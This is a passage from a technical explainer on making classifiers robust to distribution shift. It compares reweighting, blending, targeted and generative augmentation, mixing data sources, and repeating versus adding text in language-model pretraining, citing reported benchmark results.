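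The pairing rules also balance the data. Suppose $\lambda$ averages one half. When the paired images share a label, every blended waterbird combines one image on water with one on land, so the average background is half water, although 95% of the original waterbirds were on water. The same holds for landbirds, so the average background no longer differs between the labels. This requires using the 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly, much like giving them a large weight.

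Yao and colleagues compared LISA with upweighting, with group DRO, and with blending that ignores these pairing rules.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Upweighting small groups | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| Blending any two samples | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Blending within groups | 68.0 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
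| Blending within groups, plus upweighting | 87.1 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

They conclude that the gain comes from cancelling spurious links, not from the extra data that blending produces. The two image datasets support this well, because blending any two samples produces as many new images as LISA does, yet it lowered worst-group accuracy on both. CivilComments supports it less well, because blending within groups achieved 13 of LISA's 17 points there without changing the link between identity and toxicity.

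But reweighting can cancel a spurious link too. The best baseline for LISA is blending within groups plus upweighting, which has both blended samples and balanced groups. LISA beats it by 2.1 points on Waterbirds, 1.5 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, upweighting alone comes within 1.2 points of LISA. So a developer can get most of the improvement over ordinary training without adding any samples.

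The theory points the same way. Yao and colleagues study a model in which the samples of each group follow a normal distribution, all groups share one covariance, and the two labels differ in the same way in every domain. If the spurious link is strong enough, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or unrestricted blending, up to a term of order

$$\frac{p \log n}{n} + \frac{p}{\alpha n}$$

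Here $p$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is each minority group's share of the $n$ samples, so $\alpha n$ is the number of real samples in each minority group. The guarantee is useful only if $\alpha n$ is much larger than $p$. A ResNet50 passes 2,048 features to its final layer, but the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 photographs, and blending them into thousands of images does not increase $\alpha n$.

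### LISA on new domains

On five datasets with unseen test domains, LISA had the best average score of the methods compared, but by small margins. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the score from 70.3% to 77.1% on tissue slides from a new hospital, from 32.3% to 35.5% on satellite images, and by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the other three datasets.

Cancelling spurious links is a less convincing explanation for the results on the slides, satellite images and cell images. On these datasets, Yao and colleagues got the best results by blending any two samples with the same label, regardless of domain. They suggest that domain and label are only weakly linked in these datasets, which leaves little to cancel. On the slides, blending within a single hospital and label reached 75.5%. The standard deviation between runs was over 6 points, so LISA's 1.6-point lead could easily be chance. But on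 the cell images, blending within groups scored only 24.4%, compared with 31.9% for LISA, so the choice of pairs mattered.

They also varied how far the test backgrounds were from the training backgrounds in MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs. At the shortest distance, LISA reached 81.3% accuracy and the best other method 80.1%. At the longest, LISA reached 37.5% and the best other method 34.2%. LISA helped more when the test scenes were less familiar, but its accuracy still fell by 44 points, compared with 47 for ordinary training. One would expect this from blending, which mixes the training scenes but adds no new ones.

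### Changing only what should not matter

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, rely openly on outside knowledge. They sort the features of an input by whether they help to predict the label in general and whether they vary from site to site. For photographs from wildlife cameras, this gives four types:

| | Same distribution at every site | Varies by site |
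|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | The animal | The habitat |
| Doesn't help | Which way the animal faces | The particular trees in view |

Ordinary alterations such as flipping an image change only features unrelated to the species or the site. Methods that aim for complete independence from the site change every feature that varies between sites, including the habitat, which helps identify the species. For example, elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. A targeted augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat. Gao and colleagues do this by cutting out the animal and pasting it onto a background from another camera that has also photographed that species.

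Their theory concerns linear regression with $D$ training sites and unlimited samples from each. Every site has $p_{\text{dom}}$ attributes, of which only $p_{\text{robust}}$ affect the label. Let $K$ be the extra error of a model that ignores the site altogether. The expected extra error on new sites is then:

- at least $K\,(1 - D/p_{\text{dom}})$ with no augmentation or only ordinary alterations, if $D < p_{\text{dom}}$
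- exactly $K$, however many sites there are, if the augmentation randomises everything that varies by site
- at most $K$ times a term that shrinks as $\log D / D$ with targeted augmentation, once $D$ is large enough compared with $p_{\text{robust}}$.

The first bound holds even with unlimited photographs per site. With few sites, useful attributes line up with useless ones by chance, so a certain group of trees may appear to indicate savanna. More photographs from the same cameras show the same coincidence, so the number of sites is what matters, as with the five donkey beaches.

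Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 useful and 500 useless attributes, and with ten times as much variance between sites as within a site. With 200 training sites, their formulas give an extra error of at least 60% of $K$ without augmentation and at most about 6% of $K$ with it. Augmentation removes the 500 useless attributes from the problem, so the model only has to learn about the other five from the training sites. The formulas assume that the developer has correctly identified which attributes are useful.

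Ordinary alterations can still help when samples are scarce. In the simulations with 5,000 samples in total, they reduced the error by stopping the model from memorising individual samples. Targeted augmentation did much better, unless there were about a thousand sites.

### Results on cameras, microphones and hospitals

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras, bird calls from nine microphones, and tissue slides from three hospitals. For the bird calls, they pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and varied the volume. The table gives macro F1 as a percentage.

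| | Wildlife: known cameras | Wildlife: new cameras | Bird calls: known microphones | Bird calls: new microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Pasting onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Pasting onto matching backgrounds | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

Keeping the habitat the same when pasting raised the score by 1.8 points on the photographs and 4.1 on the bird calls. This is good evidence for the theory, because both versions paste onto real backgrounds and differ only in which backgrounds they allow. Even with the better version, though, the model scored only half as well on new microphones as on known ones.

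The tissue slides gave the largest gain. Laboratories stain slides in slightly different colours, and these colours happened to be linked to tumours in the training data. Randomly shifting the stain colours raised accuracy at the new hospital to 90.5%, while the best of the other methods, which included LISA, reached 75.3%. Three hospitals show little of the variation in stain colour, but pathologists know that the shade of the stain doesn't make tissue cancerous, and the augmentation puts that knowledge into the training set.

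Pretraining can supply more diversity than augmentation. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, targeted augmentation raised accuracy on images from the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%, and the score on images from new wildlife cameras from 43.5 to 45.5. Augmentation still helped, but most of the improvement came from CLIP's varied training data or its size.

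If no camera in a snowy place has photographed a donkey, the rule about matching backgrounds will never paste one onto snow, because it treats the absence as a fact about habitat. That is right for elephants in Guatemala but wrong for donkeys that weren't photographed in winter, and the training set can't be used to distinguish the two cases. A developer who knows that donkeys live in snowy places can allow the pasting, but that knowledge has to come from outside the training set. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) uses the same four types of feature and takes a middle course, varying the useful site features as well as randomising the useless ones.

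### Images from a generator

Hand-written rules work for stains and backgrounds, but they can't turn one face into another. Zietlow and colleagues generate new faces with g-SMOTE, which extends SMOTE's interpolation between existing samples to the internal codes of a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. g-SMOTE takes the code of one face, picks several close neighbours with the same label, and draws a random point from the region between them. The network then turns that point into a new face. An adaptive version checks after each training step which group does worst on held-out data and generates more faces for it.

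Adding generated faces to simple image alterations improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over 13 labels, accuracy on the worse-off gender rose from 89.15% to 89.63% with generated faces alone. RandAugment, a standard set of random image alterations, raised it to 90.17%, and using both raised it to 90.33%. The generator takes considerable effort to train, but its gain alone was less than half that of RandAugment, which takes a few lines of code.

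The models trained on generated faces also found a smaller share of the true positives, a loss that accuracy doesn't show. In a test on 10,000 images with 32 labels, the gap between the genders in this share widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points. With four groups and 160,000 images, targeting the worst group lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Image generators are well suited to medicine because some conditions are too rare for a hospital to collect many examples. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena and colleagues (2024) supplemented real tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs with images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. They reported more robust models in all three tasks and better accuracy for underrepresented groups, especially on data from new sources. Part of such a gain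 can come from a better balance of groups in the training data, as it can with extra real photographs.

### SAGE, and what its images contribute

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, generate images for groups that nobody has labelled. Their method has five steps.

1. Within each class, it clusters the training images by their CLIP features, in the hope that images with the same background end up together.
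2. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on the training set, with a new word for each cluster in the prompt.
3. It generates as many images as the training set contains, choosing clusters with probability inversely proportional to their size, and trains a network on the real and generated images together.
4. It generates a second, small set with equal numbers from every cluster.
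5. It refits the network's last layer on that small set.

With only two clusters, the rule in step 3 balances them exactly. If one has 25 images and the other 500, the method generates 525 images, about 500 for the small cluster and 25 for the large one, so both end up with 525. Before sampling, the method merges clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing, because a common scene split into many small clusters would otherwise get far too many images.

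SAGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, the best results among the methods compared that use no group labels. Methods that reweight with group labels did better on the first two datasets, where last-layer retraining reached 92.9% and 88.3%, and group DRO reached 89.9% and 88.9%. On MetaShift, last-layer retraining reached only 72.8%. A method that uses group labels only to choose its settings reached 78.3% on MetaShift, and the difference from SAGE's score is within SAGE's run-to-run variation.

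The separate tests of each component are more revealing than the final scores.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on real images | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Adding generic images from Stable Diffusion | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| Adding SAGE's images | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Real images, last layer refitted on SAGE's balanced set | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
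| Full method | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

On CelebA, adding the generated images to the training set gained 5 points, while refitting the last layer gained 38. On Waterbirds, the generated images gained 4 points and refitting gained 15. The 4-point gain comes from a single run and is about the size of the standard deviation between ordinary runs on Waterbirds, 4.2 points. The refitting figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of three sizes of the balanced set, but even the worst size gave 84.1% on Waterbirds and 79.5% on CelebA.

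Other generators fit this pattern. ASPIRE, for example, uses a language model to find spurious features and then edits them out of images. It reached 50.5% on CelebA with ordinary training and 85.5% with last-layer retraining added.

The refitting step also uses generated images, but its success with real images suggests that diversity is not the main reason it works. On Waterbirds, refitting on a balanced set of 532 real photographs gave 89.7%, slightly more than the generated set. On CelebA, the generated set scored 20 points higher than real images, but in that comparison Luo and colleagues had fitted the last layer only once and without the penalty on unhelpful features. With repeated fits and the penalty, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% using real images. The generated set mainly supplies a balanced sample without anyone having to label the groups, which is valuable in practice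 but is a contribution to reweighting.

MetaShift is the best case for diversity. The training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while some test images show shelves, a background with no training samples. Adding generated training images gained 6 points alone, and almost as much on top of the refitted last layer. But the dataset has only 1,024 training images, so the extra images may have helped just by making the training set larger.

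### Using both remedies together

If reweighting corrects proportions and new samples add variety, a model that has problems with both should need both remedies. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested each remedy alone and then both together. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then predicts the label from those scores. An expert marks the concepts that shouldn't count, and their method, CBDebug, retrains the model to rely on other concepts.

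To find the weights, CBDebug shuffles the labels of the training set, which breaks any link between labels and unwanted concepts. It then trains a classifier to tell original pairs of label $y$ and concept scores $v$ from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the classifier's probability that a pair is shuffled, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \approx \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y, v)}$$

For Waterbirds, with the background as the only unwanted concept, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and a landbird on land 0.78. These weights make bird and background independent but leave the groups unequal in size. Equal sizes would require a weight of 21.4 for the smallest group.

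The augmentation step modifies the samples with low weights. For instance, it mixes a picture of bamboo into an image of a waterbird on water and keeps the label. Each of the more than 1,000 common waterbird images can therefore roughly substitute for the 56 rare ones. The table gives results for two kinds of model, using concepts that six volunteers marked.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Original | Weights only | Augmentation only | Both |
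|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Combining weights with augmentation did best in three of the four rows. The exception was the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, where augmentation alone did nothing and weights alone gained 30 points. A likely reason is that the researchers retrained all of PIP-Net but only the last layer of the post-hoc model, and new samples can teach a network new features only if training can change its features. When a language model rather than volunteers marked the concepts, weights alone again beat the combination on Waterbirds, by 61.9% to 58.3%, and also on CelebA, by 53.3% to 51.3%.

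These differences are uncertain. The standard deviation was about 15 points for both methods with the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, and Enouen and Galhotra warn that the results vary a lot. The 30-point gain from weights is large enough to take seriously, but it is unclear whether weights or the combination works better.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, ran a fuller comparison on tables of industrial measurements, pairing each of several generators with each of several weighting methods. Their own generator is a diffusion model. It works on codes from which training has removed differences between operating conditions, and a reward steers each new sample towards its intended label and away from crowded regions. Their weighting method groups real and generated samples into clusters and gives every sample in cluster $k$ the weight

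$$w = \frac{1}{n_k}\cdot\frac{1}{(\ell_{\text{task}} + \ell_{\text{inv}})^{\beta}\; \ell_{\text{den}}^{\gamma}}$$

where $n_k$ is the size of the cluster, $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is its average prediction loss, $\ell_{\text{inv}}$ measures how much the loss varies between conditions, and $\ell_{\text{den}}$ measures how crowded the cluster is. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each part.

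This method gives samples with a high prediction loss less weight in order to discard unrealistic generated ones, whereas group DRO gives high-loss groups more weight. But a real minority can also have a high loss, so the method could give it less weight when it needs more, unless its low density raises the weight enough to compensate.

| Accuracy (%) | Neither | New weights only | Generated samples only | Both |
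|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors that age over time | 64.8 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| Faults in lorry braking systems | 90.8 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 92.6 |

On both datasets, the gain from combining generated samples with weights is close to the sum of their separate gains, and the samples contribute more than the weights. The gains are small, but this is the clearest evidence here that the two remedies can fix different faults. Results on a third dataset, from simulated jet engines, are hard to trust because the typical error is about 45 in the main comparison and about 108 in a later experiment on the same data.

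Generated samples could not make up for bad weights on the gas-sensor data. One standard method of estimating density ratios from validation data cut accuracy from 64.8% to 44.1%, and no generator raised it above 45%. The validation data did not resemble the later test period, so the weights fitted the model to the wrong mix. Cao and colleagues built their method for this situation, in which nobody has a reliable sample of the target.

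### Wrong labels, generator bias and near-copies

Every method of making samples depends on labelling the new samples correctly. Zietlow and colleagues assume that all the faces in the region between several faces with glasses also have glasses. A pasted patch of bamboo may cover the bird that the label refers to. Gao and colleagues found that blending or patching together whole images lowered performance in some of their tests, possibly because it mixed the shapes of cells from different tissue samples. Such errors do the most harm in small groups. If a developer adds 1,000 images generated as waterbirds on land and 100 of them actually show landbirds, the mislabelled images outnumber the group's 56 real photographs.

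A generator also reproduces the biases of its own training data. When Luo and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for photos of each class without describing the background, adding the images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.7 points. The generator's training images probably also showed most waterbirds on water, so its output added more examples of the spurious correlation. Fine-tuning a generator on the biased training set carries the same risk unless something such as SAGE's cluster words separates the backgrounds.

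Near-copies are harder to notice among generated images because the images look new. In SAGE, two of the clusters with unusual combinations of bird and background had only 25 training images each. Suppose a developer generates 40 images from each of 25 originals, and a model's losses on images from the same original have a correlation of 0.8. By the design effect, the 1,000 generated images count as about 31 independent ones, or about 114 if the correlation is 0.2. The number of generated images gives very little indication of which figure is closer to the truth. The developer can find out by testing the model on real photographs from places that neither the training set nor the generator's fine-tuning data included.

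## When collecting new real data helps and when it hurts

Real samples from new places can add variation that nobody thought to put into an augmentation rule or a generator's prompt. Some of the best evidence that this makes models more robust comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set built to reproduce ImageNet's own, while CLIP models lose about 6.

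CLIP differs from those models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out which of them mattered. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted test sets too, so they measured effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

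Here $\beta$ gives the shifted-set accuracy of a typical ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If models that score 60% on ImageNet usually score 48% on the shifted set, a model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 54% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 6 points.

They considered five possible causes and ruled out four:

- The size of the training set. They relied on earlier experiments, in which other researchers had trained models on random subsets of the same data. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.
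- Captions during training. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained some models on the captions and others on ordinary class labels. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting from CLIP's own trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.
- Prompts. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Over a hundred experiments with other wordings changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would.
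- The contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

That leaves the training distribution, which they also tested directly using YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images. They trained a network on the images without captions, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of the images, using class names found in the captions as labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with the captions. Both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

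This is good evidence that the choice of images matters much more than the captions. It is weaker evidence that diversity itself matters, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways and the experiments don't measure how diverse either is. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes that the models in the experiments had low accuracy. More images from the same source raise accuracy on shifted test sets, but only by as much as one would expect from the higher ImageNet accuracy.

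### Mixing sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of images and captions, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every shift. Training on Shutterstock worked best for sketches, while training on Reddit worked best for objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

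They then combined 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection from web pages. The resulting models were more robust than those trained on the worse source and less robust than those trained on the better one. Robustness also fell in between when they used all 30 million images from both sources, so doubling the data did not make up for including the worse source. As they changed the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

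Their explanation uses a linear classifier. After a suitable transformation, the accuracies of models trained on one source lie on a straight line, with shifted accuracy plotted against ordinary accuracy. Its slope is $a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how well the source matches the shifted and the ordinary test set. If a share $w$ of the data comes from the first source, the slope becomes

$$\frac{w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_2}{w\,b_1 + (1-w)\,b_2}$$

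which always lies between the two original slopes when all four numbers are positive. With $a_1/b_1 = 0.4/0.8$ and $a_2/b_2 = 0.6/0.75$, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.8, and an equal mix has a slope of about 0.65.

A larger mixed dataset can raise accuracy on both test sets even if it lowers the slope. A developer who can't predict the shift may also prefer a model that is fairly robust to all the shifts to one that is best only on sketches. Still, the result counts against adding sources just because they are different. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and increasing the proportion of data from the better ones. Most of their training sets had at most 15 million images, but they point out that CLIP models trained on this much data follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's.

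### When another hospital's patients help

A hospital with too few patients to train a good model may be able to borrow records from others. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, study the trade-off this creates, because each new source enlarges the sample but may move it away from the target. Suppose that $n_1$ of the $n$ training samples come from the first source, and that $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the divergences of the two sources from the test data. For the family of divergences they use, which includes Kullback–Leibler, the divergence of the combined training set is at most

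$$\frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

Adding a new source provably increases the divergence between the training and test data if the source is sufficiently farther from the test data than the combined set is. This loosens known bounds on the test error, but the error itself doesn't necessarily rise.

A simpler calculation includes the benefit of a larger sample. Suppose a hospital estimates its patients' average blood pressure from 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error is $20^2/100 = 4$. If it adds 100 patients from a hospital whose average differs by $\Delta$, the error becomes $\Delta^2/4 + 2$, so the new patients help only if $\Delta$ is below about 2.8. At $\Delta = 5$, the error rises from 4 to 8.25. But if the new patients get 12% of the total weight instead of half, the error falls to 3.5, lower than without them.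 Weighting can therefore make a poorly matched source useful if the developer knows roughly how large the mismatch is.

Shen and colleagues tested the trade-off using models that predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

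Their rule for choosing which hospitals to add has three steps.

1. Train a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's patients from the target hospital's.
2. Average its predicted probability, over the candidate's patients, that they come from the candidate. A score of about 0.5 means that the hospitals look alike, and a score near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart.
3. Add the hospitals with the lowest scores first.

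At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own patients had an area under the curve of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

The score is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, its correlation with the change in performance from training on the other hospital's patients was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences between the hospitals in age, sex, race or death rate did not correlate significantly with that change. With one neural network, data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved results at hospital 443.

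The effect on the worst group was also erratic. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 83.3% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75.0% to 50.0% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably caused the drop.

In these experiments, the target is the hospital that already supplies the training data, so the rule favours patients similar to those the model was already trained on, which is the opposite of adding variation. A developer who wants the model to work at other hospitals would have to compare the candidates with patients from those hospitals, and the ranking could be very different.

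### New sources can bring new shortcuts

New training data can hurt even when it comes from a place where the model will be tested. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second, and tested on both each time. The groups were patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. In 47 of 108 comparisons (about 43%), spanning four datasets and nine labels, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy, even though half of the groups came from that hospital.

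They attribute this to a spurious correlation that appears only when two hospitals' data are combined. For example, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of images in the MIMIC dataset but 1.3% in the NIH dataset, so in the combined data, recognising the hospital helps a model predict the diagnosis. A network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on the groups for which this shortcut gives the right answer and fell on the others.

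Including the new hospital's images improved worst-group accuracy in 49% of comparisons even when Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, so the benefit did not come only from having more images. Some of that improvement probably came from greater variety, and some from a closer match to the test data.

To remove the shortcut, they balanced the hospitals by discarding images, typically of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common in both. Balancing beat the unbalanced combination in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but only 33 of those 45 balanced models beat a model trained on a single hospital. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data. Theory suggests that balancing can also fail because it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease, and the two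 can still be linked among images that look alike.

Compton and colleagues tested only undersampling, so these results don't show that reweighting would fail. They also chose when to stop training by a score averaged over the two classes, without checking the groups separately, and earlier experiments found that this choice can change worst-group accuracy a lot. Their models were weak, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 16% for pneumonia. Still, the problem is serious for anyone who combines datasets, because disease rates nearly always differ between hospitals.

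### New text against repeated text

Language model developers usually give a small source more weight by repeating its text, so their experiments show how much a repeated sample is worth compared with a new one.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a formula in which $U$ tokens (words or pieces of words), repeated $R$ times after the first pass, are worth

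$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

new tokens. The constant $R^*$ was about 15, which gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent passes of new text | Average value of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
| No limit | 16 | 0% |

Repeating training text a few times is nearly as good as adding new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than after one pass through 178 billion tokens.

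Extra repeats can do harm in practice, although they never do in this formula. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model began to rise after enough passes through 200 million tokens. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated text with runs on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a new one, but the value fell in later passes, and about a quarter of the repeated-text runs they could compare ended up worse than a single pass through the same text. With a billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a 127-million-parameter model, but after about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

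The limit also depends on regularisation, as it did for group DRO. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the best penalty is stronger when there is less unique text and training is longer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) got better results from repeated text by combining weight decay with other changes, such as repacking the text into new sequences on each pass.

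Most of these experiments repeat all of the text, whereas upweighting repeats only the small source. Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied upweighting in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 training runs, some of which mixed a little German into a lot of English. If a run of 10 billion tokens is 5% German and only 50 million German tokens are available, each one appears ten times. They found that the best number of repetitions could reach 15 to 20, apparently because the constant supply of new English text stops the model from overfitting. This favours reweighting, although larger models tolerated fewer repetitions.

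But new text could still be better, even if it matched the target less closely. In an experiment with a quality filter, the top 1% of web documents contained only about 26 million tokens. After training on 30 billion tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%. The top 5% did better than the top 10% up to about 5 billion tokens, so the value of a broader selection depends on how long training lasts.

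The best weight also depends on the length of training. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text. A trial with a sixteenth of the training tokens missed the best Wikipedia share for a 1.17-billion-parameter model by 85 percentage points. This happened because the articles repeated much less often in the trial, so a large share did no harm. When they also cut the articles to a sixteenth, so that they repeated as often as in the full run, the error was 10 points. Tuning group weights in short trials could lead to the same problem.

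Except for the one on the quality filter, these experiments mostly compare repeating text with adding new text from the same source, and they test on that source. They show when a source is too small for its weight, but not how much worse a model performs because the source lacks a whole kind of text, since the test text lacks it too.

### What group labels and new samples cost

Most reweighting methods need group labels, though some need them for only a small part of the data. New samples must be collected and labeled, and collecting them often requires consent. Which approach takes less work depends a lot on how rare the missing cases are. Reweighting Waterbirds requires recording the background of 4,795 photographs, or of a few hundred for last-layer retraining. Finding 500 more waterbirds on land by random sampling from the same source would require looking through about 43,000 photographs.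 A photographer who looks for waterbirds in forests would need far fewer, but the developer must already know which combination is rare to plan that search.

Medical data are particularly hard to obtain. Shen and colleagues note that hospitals need common recording standards and years of planning before they can combine their records. Patients also may not want a hospital to record their ethnicity or sexual orientation for use as group labels. If the hospital has no such records, reweighting by those groups is difficult too.

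Captions contributed to CLIP's robustness indirectly, by allowing OpenAI to train on a very wide range of images without assigning each one to a class. When Fang and colleagues searched YFCC's captions for ImageNet class names, they could label only 11.4% of the images. A developer who insists on clean class labels may therefore discard much of the variety.

### Collecting what is missing

New photographs of donkeys would be useful if they were taken in snow or indoors, since more from the same five beaches would add very little. Even twenty photographs of donkeys in snow would make it possible to upweight that group.

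But if the photographer uses a new camera and photographs only donkeys with it, the marks that camera leaves on its images will predict "donkey", just as the marks of a hospital predicted pneumonia. It is safer to photograph horses and donkeys in the same places with the same camera, in similar proportions.

To find out what is missing, a developer could use Shen and colleagues' classifier to compare the training data with samples from where the model will be used. A version that ignored the labels worked as well as the full one, so unlabelled samples may be enough. On chest X-rays, however, the classifier would probably tell any two hospitals apart by marks that have nothing to do with disease, so the developer would learn little from a high score about which patients were missing.

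A small labelled test set is more direct. A hundred photographs of donkeys in snow are enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 50%, and they cost much less than a new training set. If the model already does well on them, adding similar photographs to the training set may change little, as with the missing colour in Alloula and colleagues' digit experiment.
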